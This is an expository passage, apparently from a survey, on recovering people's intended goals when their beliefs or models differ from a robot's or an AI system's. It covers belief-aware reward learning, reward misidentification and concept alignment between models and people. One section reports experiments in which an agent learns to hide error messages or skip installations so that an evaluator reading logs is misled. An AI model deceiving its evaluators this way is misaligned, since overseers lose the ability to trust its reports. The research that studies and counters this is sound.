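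Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hard scenario 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. The average answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the reward-only method, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that some walkers might not notice the notches, and that walkers always choose their favourite goal if they think they can reach it. The study therefore shows that people can use this information, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

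### Goals for the world the user believes in

Users can also be wrong about what a robot can do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes someone who asks a household robot for tea and suggests that it fetch the ladder, climb to the top of the cupboard and brew the good tea leaves kept there. The robot can't climb ladders. If it pursues only the stated goal, it will use the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

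The plan still contains information about what she wants if the robot interprets it using her model of the robot.

1. Simulate her plan in her model. The end state contains everything she expects to be true, including that the tea is made, the leaves are good and the robot has used the ladder. Her real goal must lie somewhere between the stated goal and this full list.
2. If the robot can make the whole list true in its own way, it does so and asks nothing.
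3. Otherwise, estimate how likely each item is to be part of her goal. An item scores highly if it explains the length of her plan, with a probability proportional to exp(−β·|cost of her plan − cost of the cheapest plan that includes the item|). If her plan takes eight steps and plain tea takes four, good leaves get a weight of 1 at β = 1, and an item that adds no steps gets about 0.02.
4. Ask about the items whose answers would be most useful. Stop when the robot can't achieve everything she has confirmed, or when it finds a plan that achieves all of that plus every item it hasn't asked about.

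The robot asks her about one item at a time because she can't list everything herself. She would never think to say that tea needs water, but she can answer if the robot asks whether she would mind tea without it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems with simulated users. They deleted one item from each goal and made the user's model by randomly deleting some of the conditions and side effects of actions. In 13 problems, the robot didn't need to ask any questions because it could achieve the whole list. It avoided few questions in the block-stacking problems, and in one of them it asked about an average of 6.4 of 7 items. The longest interaction averaged 29 questions out of a possible 55, enough to make most people impatient.

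*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to reward functions. A supervisor wants an agent to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches. She rewards pressing the left-hand switch because she thinks it leads there, but she has the switches the wrong way round. A reward for pressing the right-hand switch would work, yet she would reject it because in her model that switch leads to the unsafe state. The paper proves more generally that, for some pairs of models, no reward function produces the expected outcome in both. It concludes that a robot should recover the user's expectations instead of searching for one "true" reward.

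The example is less general than it looks because the paper attaches rewards to actions. The agent cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can reward it only for pressing switches. If she could reward the safe state itself, the agent would press whichever switch led there. Stating goals as outcomes therefore avoids some of these errors, but not all, because people leave out outcomes they consider inevitable, such as the water in the tea, or impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

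The algorithm uses the stated reward and the user's model to identify states that no optimal policy visits, which are possibly forbidden, and states that every optimal policy visits, which are possible goals. The robot then looks for a policy in its own model that avoids the first set and reaches the second, and asks the user about any states that prevent this. In grid worlds of up to 12 by 12 squares, it asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. By design, it violated no expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, violated between 0.9 and 6 on average. But that version couldn't ask questions, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of modelling the user from the benefit of asking her.

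Both methods require the user's exact model of the robot. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, need only a set of possible models. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum and expects to pass certain landmarks on the way. She doesn't mention them because she has never heard of the metro and thinks every route passes them. The robot looks for such bottlenecks, states that every successful route must visit in one of the user's possible models, and asks about them when it can't visit them all. On 8-by-8 grids it needed about 3.2 questions, while asking about every bottleneck took 11.6 in three of the four environments. In the fourth there was no saving. These users were simulated too. (Other work, such as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), models what people believe an AI system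 did when they see only part of its behaviour.)

### Would more data fix it?

Enough feedback would remove some of these errors, but not all. For example, if the coffee robot had features for both the bowl and the laptop, a few demonstrations on desks where the two stood apart would show which one mattered.

The same demonstrations cause a different problem if the robot has no laptop feature. Suppose the owner takes the detour equally often on desks with the bowl beside the laptop and desks with the bowl beside the detour. A negative weight on the bowl explains the first group but makes the second harder to explain. If the weight on length stays at −1, the best weight for the bowl is exactly zero, and the robot drives over the laptop on every desk. If the robot can also adjust β, the best fit is β = 0, which means the robot models a careful owner as picking routes at random. *Epistemic Traps*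 (2026) defines misspecification as this kind of failure, in which even the best model available to the learner keeps some error however much data the learner gets.

A developer could instead let the robot learn from raw camera images, which include the laptop. But Bobu and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that performing well across many situations can take thousands of demonstrations per task, and these may not represent the eventual user. Large networks also pick up whatever happens to correlate with the right answer.

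Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much data helps. They trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot trajectories. The better trajectory in each pair was chosen using a programmed "true" reward, so there was no human error, and the networks received all the information this reward depended on. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

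| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing behaviour received higher learned rewards than the successful behaviour, so the fault lay in the rewards, not in the training that followed. In the feeding task, almost every example showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, rather than a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

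Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the feeding robot's inputs. Success with the learned reward fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward with the same inputs still succeeded 99.0% of the time. Hiding the food therefore left the robot able to feed the patient but unable to learn from comparisons that the food mattered.

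Neither more data nor a larger network was enough for the scratching task. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added one input recording whether the robot had scratched the itch, even though the network already had enough information to work this out.

These networks were small and trained from scratch, and the comparisons covered a narrow range of behaviour. Comparisons that showed the spoon behind the patient's head would probably have corrected the feeding reward. But nobody would have known to collect them without suspecting that the network might learn a signed difference instead of a distance.

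## When can the intended goal be recovered in spite of the mismatch?

The robots described so far treat a person's feedback as a judgement of what the robot actually did. This fails when the person is mistaken about what the robot did. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged its attempts to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes seemed to be holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so people gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

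In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré propose treating feedback as a judgement of what the person believes happened. If we know that she thought the hand was holding the ball, we can infer from her approval that she wants it to hold the ball, and reward that from then on. Their paper is a theoretical analysis of how much of a person's goal we could recover if we knew how her beliefs depend on what she sees.

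A human belief model has these parts:

- The feature set Ω contains the properties of a trajectory that matter to the person, such as whether the hand is holding the ball.
- The ontology λ lists how strongly each feature is really present in a trajectory ξ. (The paper uses "ontology" for this function, which is narrower than a whole stock of concepts.)
- The feature belief function ε lists how strongly the person thinks each feature is present when she receives an observation o, such as a video.
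- The reward object R gives the value she places on each feature.

The true return and the return she reports use the same rewards but different feature strengths:

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω)

G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) · R(ω)

Both sums run over the features ω in Ω. Suppose holding the ball is the only feature and is worth 1. When the hand is merely in front of the ball, the true return is 0, but the person believes the feature has strength 1 and reports a return of 1. She doesn't have to be able to work out λ herself. If the trajectory is an attempted proof, one feature could be whether the proof is correct, which she may not be competent to judge. (Bobu and colleagues' φ_H, which starts from the person's observations, corresponds to ε here.)

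### What feedback leaves open

Let Λ be a matrix with one row of feature strengths, λ(ξ), for every possible trajectory, and let E be a matrix with one row, ε(o), for every observation. The true returns are then ΛR and the reported returns are ER. A system that knows both matrices can look for a reward object that reproduces the reports. Two reward objects R and R′ give identical reports exactly when E(R − R′) = 0, so even perfect feedback narrows the true return function only to the set

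G + Λ(ker E ∩ V)

Here ker E is the kernel of E, the set of reward objects that would make every report zero, and V is the set of reward objects that we consider valid before seeing any feedback. Lang and Forré call Λ(ker E ∩ V) the ambiguity. It consists of the returns of valid reward objects that, given the person's beliefs, would make every report zero. If it contains only zero, the belief model is complete, and her feedback determines the return of every possible trajectory.

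A model is complete, for example, if every trajectory's feature list is a weighted sum of feature lists that she believed at some point. If λ(ξ) = Σ cᵢ ε(oᵢ), then G(ξ) = Σ cᵢ G_O(oᵢ), so we can calculate the return of ξ from her reports. This works even if she was wrong about every trajectory she judged, as long as we know what she believed about them.

The paper illustrates this with an AI system that tells stories. A person's reports on four observations are −3, 1, 0 and 4, and the recovered rewards are −2, 2, 1 and −1. The features and strengths below are made up to fit those numbers.

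| Observation | Gore | Humour | Suspense | Padding | Reported return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Story 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Story 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Story 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The strengths are what the reader believes about each story. Stories 1 and 2 both contain padding, and replacing gore with humour raises the return by 4, so humour is worth 4 more than gore. The two cancel out in story 3, so humour is worth 2 and gore −2. Padding must then be worth −1 to explain story 1's return, and suspense 1 to explain story 4's.

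Suppose the reader skims a fifth story, believes it has humour and suspense of strength 1 each, and reports a return of 3. The last chapter, which she didn't reach, contains gore of strength 2. Ordinary reward learning would teach the system that this story is worth 3. The recovered rewards give it a return of 2 + 1 − 4 = −1.

The paper's code-review example shows what happens when the person never notices a feature. Suppose working code is worth 3 to a reviewer, readable code 1 and a security vulnerability −10. She reports 4 for code that works and is readable, and 3 for code that works but is hard to read. These reports determine the first two rewards. But she never spots vulnerabilities, so her belief that one is present is always zero, and any reward v for a vulnerability fits her reports equally well. Working, readable code with a vulnerability has a return of 4 + v, where v could be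 −10 or +10.

One more observation fixes this. The developers show the reviewer some working, readable code and demonstrate how an attacker could break into it. She now believes the code has a vulnerability and reports −6, which gives v = −10. She still can't find vulnerabilities in ordinary code, but she doesn't need to as long as the system can. The demonstration can be staged, since Lang and Forré allow observations to be simulations that probe her opinion of particular situations.

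The ambiguity can also disappear without new observations. If no possible program contained a vulnerability, the reward for vulnerabilities would never affect a return. If the developers knew in advance that she dislikes every kind of security flaw equally, V would contain only reward objects with that property, and her reports on a flaw she notices would determine the rewards for the others.

### Using a richer set of features

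Nobody has a list of the features a real person cares about, let alone a function that gives her beliefs about them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that earlier methods for modelling evaluators' beliefs need hand-specified belief states, which don't carry over to open-ended tasks. Because the person's model isn't known, Lang and Forré consider replacing it with a richer one that covers it, meaning that the richer model can represent every return function and every set of reports that hers allows.

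Write λ̂ and ε̂ for the richer model's ontology and beliefs. It covers the person's model if there is a linear ontology translation Ψ, a matrix that turns the richer features into hers, with

Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) and Ψε̂(o) = ε(o)

for every trajectory and observation. Her reward object R then has a counterpart ΨᵀR in the richer model. It gives the same returns, because λ̂(ξ)·(ΨᵀR) = (Ψλ̂(ξ))·R = λ(ξ)·R, and the same calculation works for her reports. If the richer model is also complete, a system can fit it to her reports and get the correct returns without ever finding out what Ψ or her features are.

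Suppose the coffee robot's owner has one feature for closeness to electronics, with a weight of −2, and the richer model has separate features for closeness to laptops and to phones. The translation adds the two, so the model can represent her goal by giving each a weight of −2. The condition on beliefs matters when a phone is hidden under a newspaper. If the coffee passes the laptop at a closeness of 0.6 and the phone at 0.5, the owner notices only the laptop and reports a score of −1.2 (ignoring the length of the path). If the phone weight is then inferred on the wrong assumption that she noticed the phone, with the laptop weight already known to be −2, it comes out as 0, as if she didn't mind coffee near phones.

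A richer model also needs more feedback. If the owner sees only desks with laptops, her one-feature model is complete, and its weight of −2 applies to phones too. The two-feature model isn't complete, because her reports don't determine the weight for phones. Adding features makes a model more likely to cover hers, but her observations must then be more varied to determine all the weights.

Lang and Forré tentatively propose building the richer model from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model. In outline, the formulas suggest this procedure:

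1. Give the foundation model a full record of what the AI system did, and use the numbers it computes internally as λ̂.
2. Adapt the model so that, given only what the person saw, its internal numbers represent what she would believe. Use these as ε̂.
3. Find weights for ε̂ that reproduce her feedback.
4. Apply the same weights to λ̂ and train the AI system to maximise the result.

The second step is the hardest, because the model has to represent the person's mistakes, including her failure to notice the phone, in the same features it uses for the facts. The third step could require many observations. If the internal representation has 4,096 numbers and the possible trajectories vary along all of them, completeness requires at least 4,096 observations with independent belief vectors, unless V rules out some of the weightings.

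The authors' reason for hoping that a linear translation exists comes from sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after turning it into an intermediate list of numbers. In a sparse autoencoder for a language model, the input is the model's internal vector x, and the intermediate list f is usually much longer than x but has few non-zero entries at a time:

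f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = W′f + b′

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of the entries in f. Researchers then examine which texts make a given entry large. The paper cites 2023 work by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues, which found that many entries correspond to something a person can recognise.

These results make the proposal more plausible, but they don't show that the theorem's conditions hold. The max in the formula sets negative values to zero, so the step from x to f isn't quite linear. Researchers also interpret the entries after training, and a particular person's goal may not depend on the features that people can recognise. (How far capable models have human concepts at all is a separate empirical question.) The autoencoders don't test the condition on beliefs either, since a model could represent a vulnerability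 recognisably and still have no representation of a reviewer who has missed it.

### Did she miss it, or does she not mind?

Lang and Forré assume that we know the person's beliefs. A system might instead try to infer them from the same feedback it uses to infer her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a discouraging result about a more general version of this problem. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. The system knows her policy, which specifies what she would do in every state, and has to work out which reward function and planner produced it.

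Any reward function is consistent with a person's behavior, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs her actual policy. Watching her in more situations won't help, since the proof already assumes that the system can predict everything she does.

Results like this often go away once we prefer simpler explanations, but this one doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and some absurd ones contain almost nothing else:

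- She wants nothing and follows her policy anyway.
- She wants to take exactly the actions she takes, and always picks the one with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid exactly the actions she takes, and always picks the one with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible explanation would need more information, such as why irrelevant numbers sway the price that people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are therefore longer than the absurd ones. Their argument for this is mostly qualitative. They are on firmer ground with another comparison, in which they take the sensible explanation and reverse both the rewards and the planner. The result is about equally simple and predicts the same behaviour, but the person now wants the opposite of everything she actually wants and is reliably bad at getting it. (Both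 comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, because some contrived language can make any explanation short.)

The code reviewer is a small example of the same problem. When she approves working, readable code that contains a vulnerability, she may dislike vulnerabilities but have missed this one, or she may have noticed it and not mind. In the belief model, the first explanation has a belief of 0 and a reward of −10, and the second has a belief of 1 and a reward of 0. Both predict a report of 4. If the system settles on the second explanation, the reward it infers won't discourage it from writing vulnerable code.

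Most people would guess that the reviewer missed it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can agree about one another's mistakes only because they share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system needs some of these assumptions built in. Demonstrating an attack helps settle what the reviewer wants, but only if we assume she understands the demonstration and reports her honest opinion of it.

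The theorem doesn't establish how many such assumptions a system needs, but the authors hope that a few would be enough. Rane and colleagues' joint method is encouraging because it worked by assuming that the simulated walkers plan sensibly based on their own picture of the grid.

### How accurate does the belief model have to be?

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with an earlier version of the theory, in which a belief is a probability distribution over everything the AI system might have done. Lang and Forré switched to features because nobody forms beliefs about entire sequences of states. In the experiments, an agent installs software on a computer, and a simulated evaluator sees only the log. In one scenario, the agent can hide error messages. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the evaluator cannot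 distinguish it from a skipped installation. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the evaluator finds the detailed log annoying to read.

Across two settings of each scenario, ordinary learning from feedback never found the best policy. A version given the evaluator's exact beliefs found it in three of the four cases. For example, when the evaluator was 90% sure that an empty log meant a successful installation, ordinary learning produced an agent that skipped the installation, while the version given this belief produced one that carried it out.

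In the remaining case, both versions taught the agent to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the two rewards. The theory predicts a similar ambiguity in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The theory therefore explains only two of the successes, both in tiny environments where the learner had the evaluator's exact choice probabilities and exact beliefs.

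Real models of a person's beliefs will be approximate, but Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The size of the errors in the returns also depends on how strongly the person's beliefs reflect each feature. Suppose the code reviewer's belief that there is a vulnerability is 0.1. If the reward for a vulnerability is −10, this belief lowers her report by 1. If the system assumes that her belief was 0.2, it infers a reward of −5, which is half the true penalty.

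Experiments with real people suggest that errors of this kind are likely. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's preferences depend on how capable they think a system is. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. Each pair had a faster clip and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

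The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. The analysis used 46 people per group and counted only answers given with extreme confidence. Even so, the effect is a problem for a function ε that gives one fixed set of beliefs for each clip, because people's judgements of the clips depended on what they had watched beforehand. A belief model would have to account for that history.

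Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.36 with feedback from a simulated labeller who knew this, and −8.45 with feedback from one who assumed it never moved at random. But when it moved at random a tenth of the time, feedback from the labeller who assumed it never did so led to the higher return, 3.11 compared with 1.47. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers representative examples of what the system currently does, which would make their beliefs more accurate and leave less for a model to correct.

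Giving people more information can backfire, though. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked people to evaluate an AI system's answers. Participants became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The repair in the code-review example works only if the extra observation changes the reviewer's belief in the way the model predicts. A reviewer who already trusts the system might dismiss the attack as unrealistic.

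Developers could also estimate how reliable people's judgement is without modelling what they believe in each case. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adding annotators' knowledge and judgement to the Bradley–Terry model of choice. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses disagreements between annotators to alternately estimate the underlying preference in each comparison and the reliability of each annotator. This should help when some annotators are careless or lack expertise, but if all the annotators miss the same vulnerability, there is no disagreement to learn from.

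### Goals that don't add up

The formulas for the return add up separate features, but many goals depend on combinations. The owner of the coffee robot minds a full cup beside the laptop, but not a full cup on the other side of the desk or an empty cup beside the laptop. If "full" and "beside the laptop" are each worth 0, adding them can't give the combination a value of −2.

We can fix this by adding a feature for the combination. This always works if we add enough features, and Lang and Forré show that ordinary reward functions fit their framework if every possible transition between states counts as a feature. So assuming a linear return doesn't by itself exclude any goals. But every added feature has to appear somewhere in the person's beliefs before her feedback can determine its reward. At the extreme, with a separate feature for every trajectory, we could learn nothing about one trajectory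 from her opinion of another. The method therefore works only if people's goals depend on a manageable number of features.

It also needs those features to stay the same while the feedback comes in. After watching the attack, the code reviewer may start to worry about the outside software the code depends on, which she had never considered. Her earlier and later reviews would then be based on different features. If the system combines them all in a single set of equations, it may recover rewards that she didn't hold at either time.

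## Do capable models come to share human concepts on their own?

Lang and Forré's method needs a large model whose internal numbers already cover whatever a person cares about. Training on human examples can't guarantee this, because any finite set of examples fits many concepts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are grue, those first examined from 2050 onward will be blue rather than green, and no emerald examined before then is evidence for one colour over the other.

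It is tempting to reply that "green" is simpler, since its definition doesn't mention a date. Goodman answered that this depends on the vocabulary you start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise", so for them our word is the one that needs a date. (Armstrong and Mindermann had to assume a reasonable programming language for much the same reason.)

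The heated mug is an everyday example of the grue problem, because "contains circuits" and "liquid will ruin it" applied to the same objects until the mug arrived. If the owner has labelled ten objects and the robot will meet twenty more, her labels fit all 2²⁰ (over a million) ways of sorting the new ones into two groups.

Quine's "gavagai" is harder in one respect, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" predict exactly the same sights, so no future observation will distinguish them. Quine later argued more generally that two theories can make identical predictions but have quite different internal structures. A machine could therefore predict the world as well as we do using concepts that match none of ours.

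### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note that babies pick up a new word from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide variety of minds in the same world, including machines, will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because some summaries of the world are much more useful than others.

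Temperature is a good example. A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, but if you want to use a measurement at one end to predict what happens at the other, almost nothing about them is useful except their temperature, so an alien physicist would have the same reason to track it.

Wentworth and Lorell state this mathematically. They split the observations into parts, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of the gas. An inferred quantity Λ, called a latent, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

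- Mediation: once you know Λ, neither part helps you predict the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either part alone. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is a small allowance for error. (One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.)

Suppose we flip a bent coin 1,000 times and call the first 500 flips X₁ and the rest X₂. Given the coin's bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the batches will usually give estimates of the bias within six percentage points of each other, so redundancy holds approximately. The bias is therefore close to a natural latent, though two observers could expect to agree on it only approximately.

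The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different latents. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so it must contain everything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because she can compute it from either part.

Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice can then be sure of a translation only if X₁ determines her latent. By the same argument, X₂ must also determine it, so her latent has to meet the redundancy condition.

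The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met, as an example from Wentworth and Lorell shows. A coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and is flipped in two batches of 1,000. One latent is the exact bias, and the other is the side that comes up more often in the first batch (they use the median, which is equivalent). Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always name that side, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty about the side, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, well below that limit.

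The average is a little misleading, though. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53, and for most coins there is practically none. For a perfectly fair coin, knowing the bias doesn't help you predict which side will lead. So a translation between two agents can be very good on average and still fail completely in a few cases.

### What the theorem assumes

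The theorem requires the two agents to give the same probabilities to everything in X₁ and X₂. It therefore doesn't address the grue problem, because someone who expects emeralds to be green and someone who expects them to be grue disagree about what color emeralds will be in 2050. It does answer Quine's problem, because "there is a rabbit" and "there are undetached rabbit parts" each determine the other and so count as the same latent.

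The agents must also split the world into the same parts, and Bob's latent has to explain everything that links those parts. Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires the parts to share some quantity that anyone could determine with certainty from either part, and to be otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell give temperature and the bias of a die as examples. Nobody knows whether "fragile" or "liquid will ruin it" comes close to meeting these conditions. The coin in the sealed box from de Blanc's method doesn't, since no observation reveals which side is up.

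The theorem's biggest gap, for someone who wants to give a machine a goal, is that it places no limit on how complicated the translation may be. If Bob can use X₁ as his latent, he can use raw data, and a machine's raw camera images can contain the laptop while the machine still lacks a usable concept of it. Wentworth and Lorell argue that trained systems will represent natural latents more directly. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what the parts have in common, so a system with limited capacity should tend to compute it as a step in getting from one part to another. They offer this as an intuition, and it needs checking against real models.

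### Do people and models find the same things similar?

The most common check is to ask which of three objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, is the odd one out. An algorithm can use many such answers to build a map that puts objects close together if people tend to treat them as similar. The largest collection, THINGS, contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that even a perfect model would match an individual's answer only about 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, because people often disagree. Representations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell short of that 68%.

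*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a study in which Du and colleagues built maps from the answers of people, ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model. The models' maps aligned strongly with the human one, and many of their 66 dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as "animal-related".

If capable models converge on human concepts, more capable models should have maps closer to the human one. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 77 open models. They chose 128 objects from THINGS and asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Is y or z more like x?" They then rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to fit the human one, and measured how much of the variation in the human map the fitted map explained.

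Larger models did better (a correlation of 0.45 with the number of parameters), but size was not a significant predictor once the analysis included the models' other properties. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models with much weaker benchmark results, while FastText, a far smaller model that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored notably high. The predictors were broadly similar for a set of 213 emotion words.

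This is poor evidence that human concepts emerge from capability alone. The role of instruction tuning is also ambiguous. It may bring a model's concepts closer to ours, or it may only make the model better at answering questions, since a model that answers badly would produce a noisy map whatever its concepts are. The success of FastText also suggests that a model can pass this test using fairly crude statistics about which words occur together.

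In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of relying on models' answers to questions by examining their internal vectors instead. The human data came from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. For each of more than 40 language models, they sorted the items' vectors into clusters and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, a typical model's best layer scored about 0.55. BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

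Models matched people much less well on how typical an item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model whose vectors reflected this would place "robin" closer than "penguin" to "bird". The correlation between closeness and human ratings was below 0.2 for most models, and the layers that were best at separating categories tended to be worse at typicality. So a model can group items as "clothing" roughly as people do without capturing that people see a dress as a clear case and a sticking plaster as a doubtful one. This matters for specifying goals because people and models are most likely to classify doubtful cases differently.

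The typicality result may understate what models have learned. Shani and colleagues compared vectors rather than asking the models which bird was more typical, and a modern chatbot would very probably pick the robin. They also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because they needed access to the vectors.

They also report that models' clusters are more efficient than human categories, and conclude that models give up nuance for the sake of compression. This finding needs more caution. Their efficiency score adds the information that a cluster label carries about an item to the spread of the items within each cluster. They measured that spread in the model's own vector space and made the clusters with k-means, an algorithm that works by reducing this spread, so the score was likely to favor the models' clusters over human categories from the start.

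### Training a vision model toward human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found a clearer departure from human concepts and then largely removed it. They collected new odd-one-out answers about images at three levels. Some questions compared broadly different things, some compared members of the same category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. Several vision models answered them before and after this training procedure, known as AligNet:

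1. Take a large vision model and fit a linear map (plus a shift) that makes its representations predict human answers from THINGS. Use the result as a teacher.
2. Sort a large set of photographs into clusters with the teacher, draw triplets from the clusters, and have the teacher judge them. This produces as many human-like answers as needed.
3. Train other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including how confident it was.

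| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

(A model can beat the agreement among people because the correct answer is the majority's, and individuals often depart from it.)

Before the extra training, the worst model did barely better than guessing on broad questions. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background, but after the training it placed them with other animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that also handles text, did about as well as the better vision models had before the extra training, so adding language did not solve the problem.

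These models had therefore not come to share the human hierarchy of concepts on their own. The teacher's result is encouraging, though. The teacher differs from an ordinary vision model only by a linear map, and it got 61.7% on THINGS, where the human ceiling was 66.7%. Bobu and colleagues' alignment score also allows a linear map, so by that standard the teacher's underlying model already had most of the concepts, even if the similarities between its representations didn't reflect them.

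### Do models converge on one another?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between an image model and a text model, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality. If that were true, people might be approaching that model too.

Similarity scores can rise with model size for uninteresting reasons. Larger models have more layers, for example, so researchers who report the best match between any two layers are more likely to find a high score by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by shuffling the data so that any remaining similarity was accidental. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth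 in similarity then largely disappeared for measures that compare whole maps but remained for measures that compare each item's nearest neighbours. Larger models increasingly placed the same items nearest to a laptop, say a tablet and a phone, but not at the same distances.

However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match across layers, so models may still be converging on a shared overall map. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some form of convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

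Models could come to share a concept that no human has, because they train on similar data with similar methods. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models with different training objectives had fairly dissimilar representations at first, and became much more alike after learning from human judgements. At least part of the convergence in that experiment therefore came from the human judgements.

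### Concepts in single neurons

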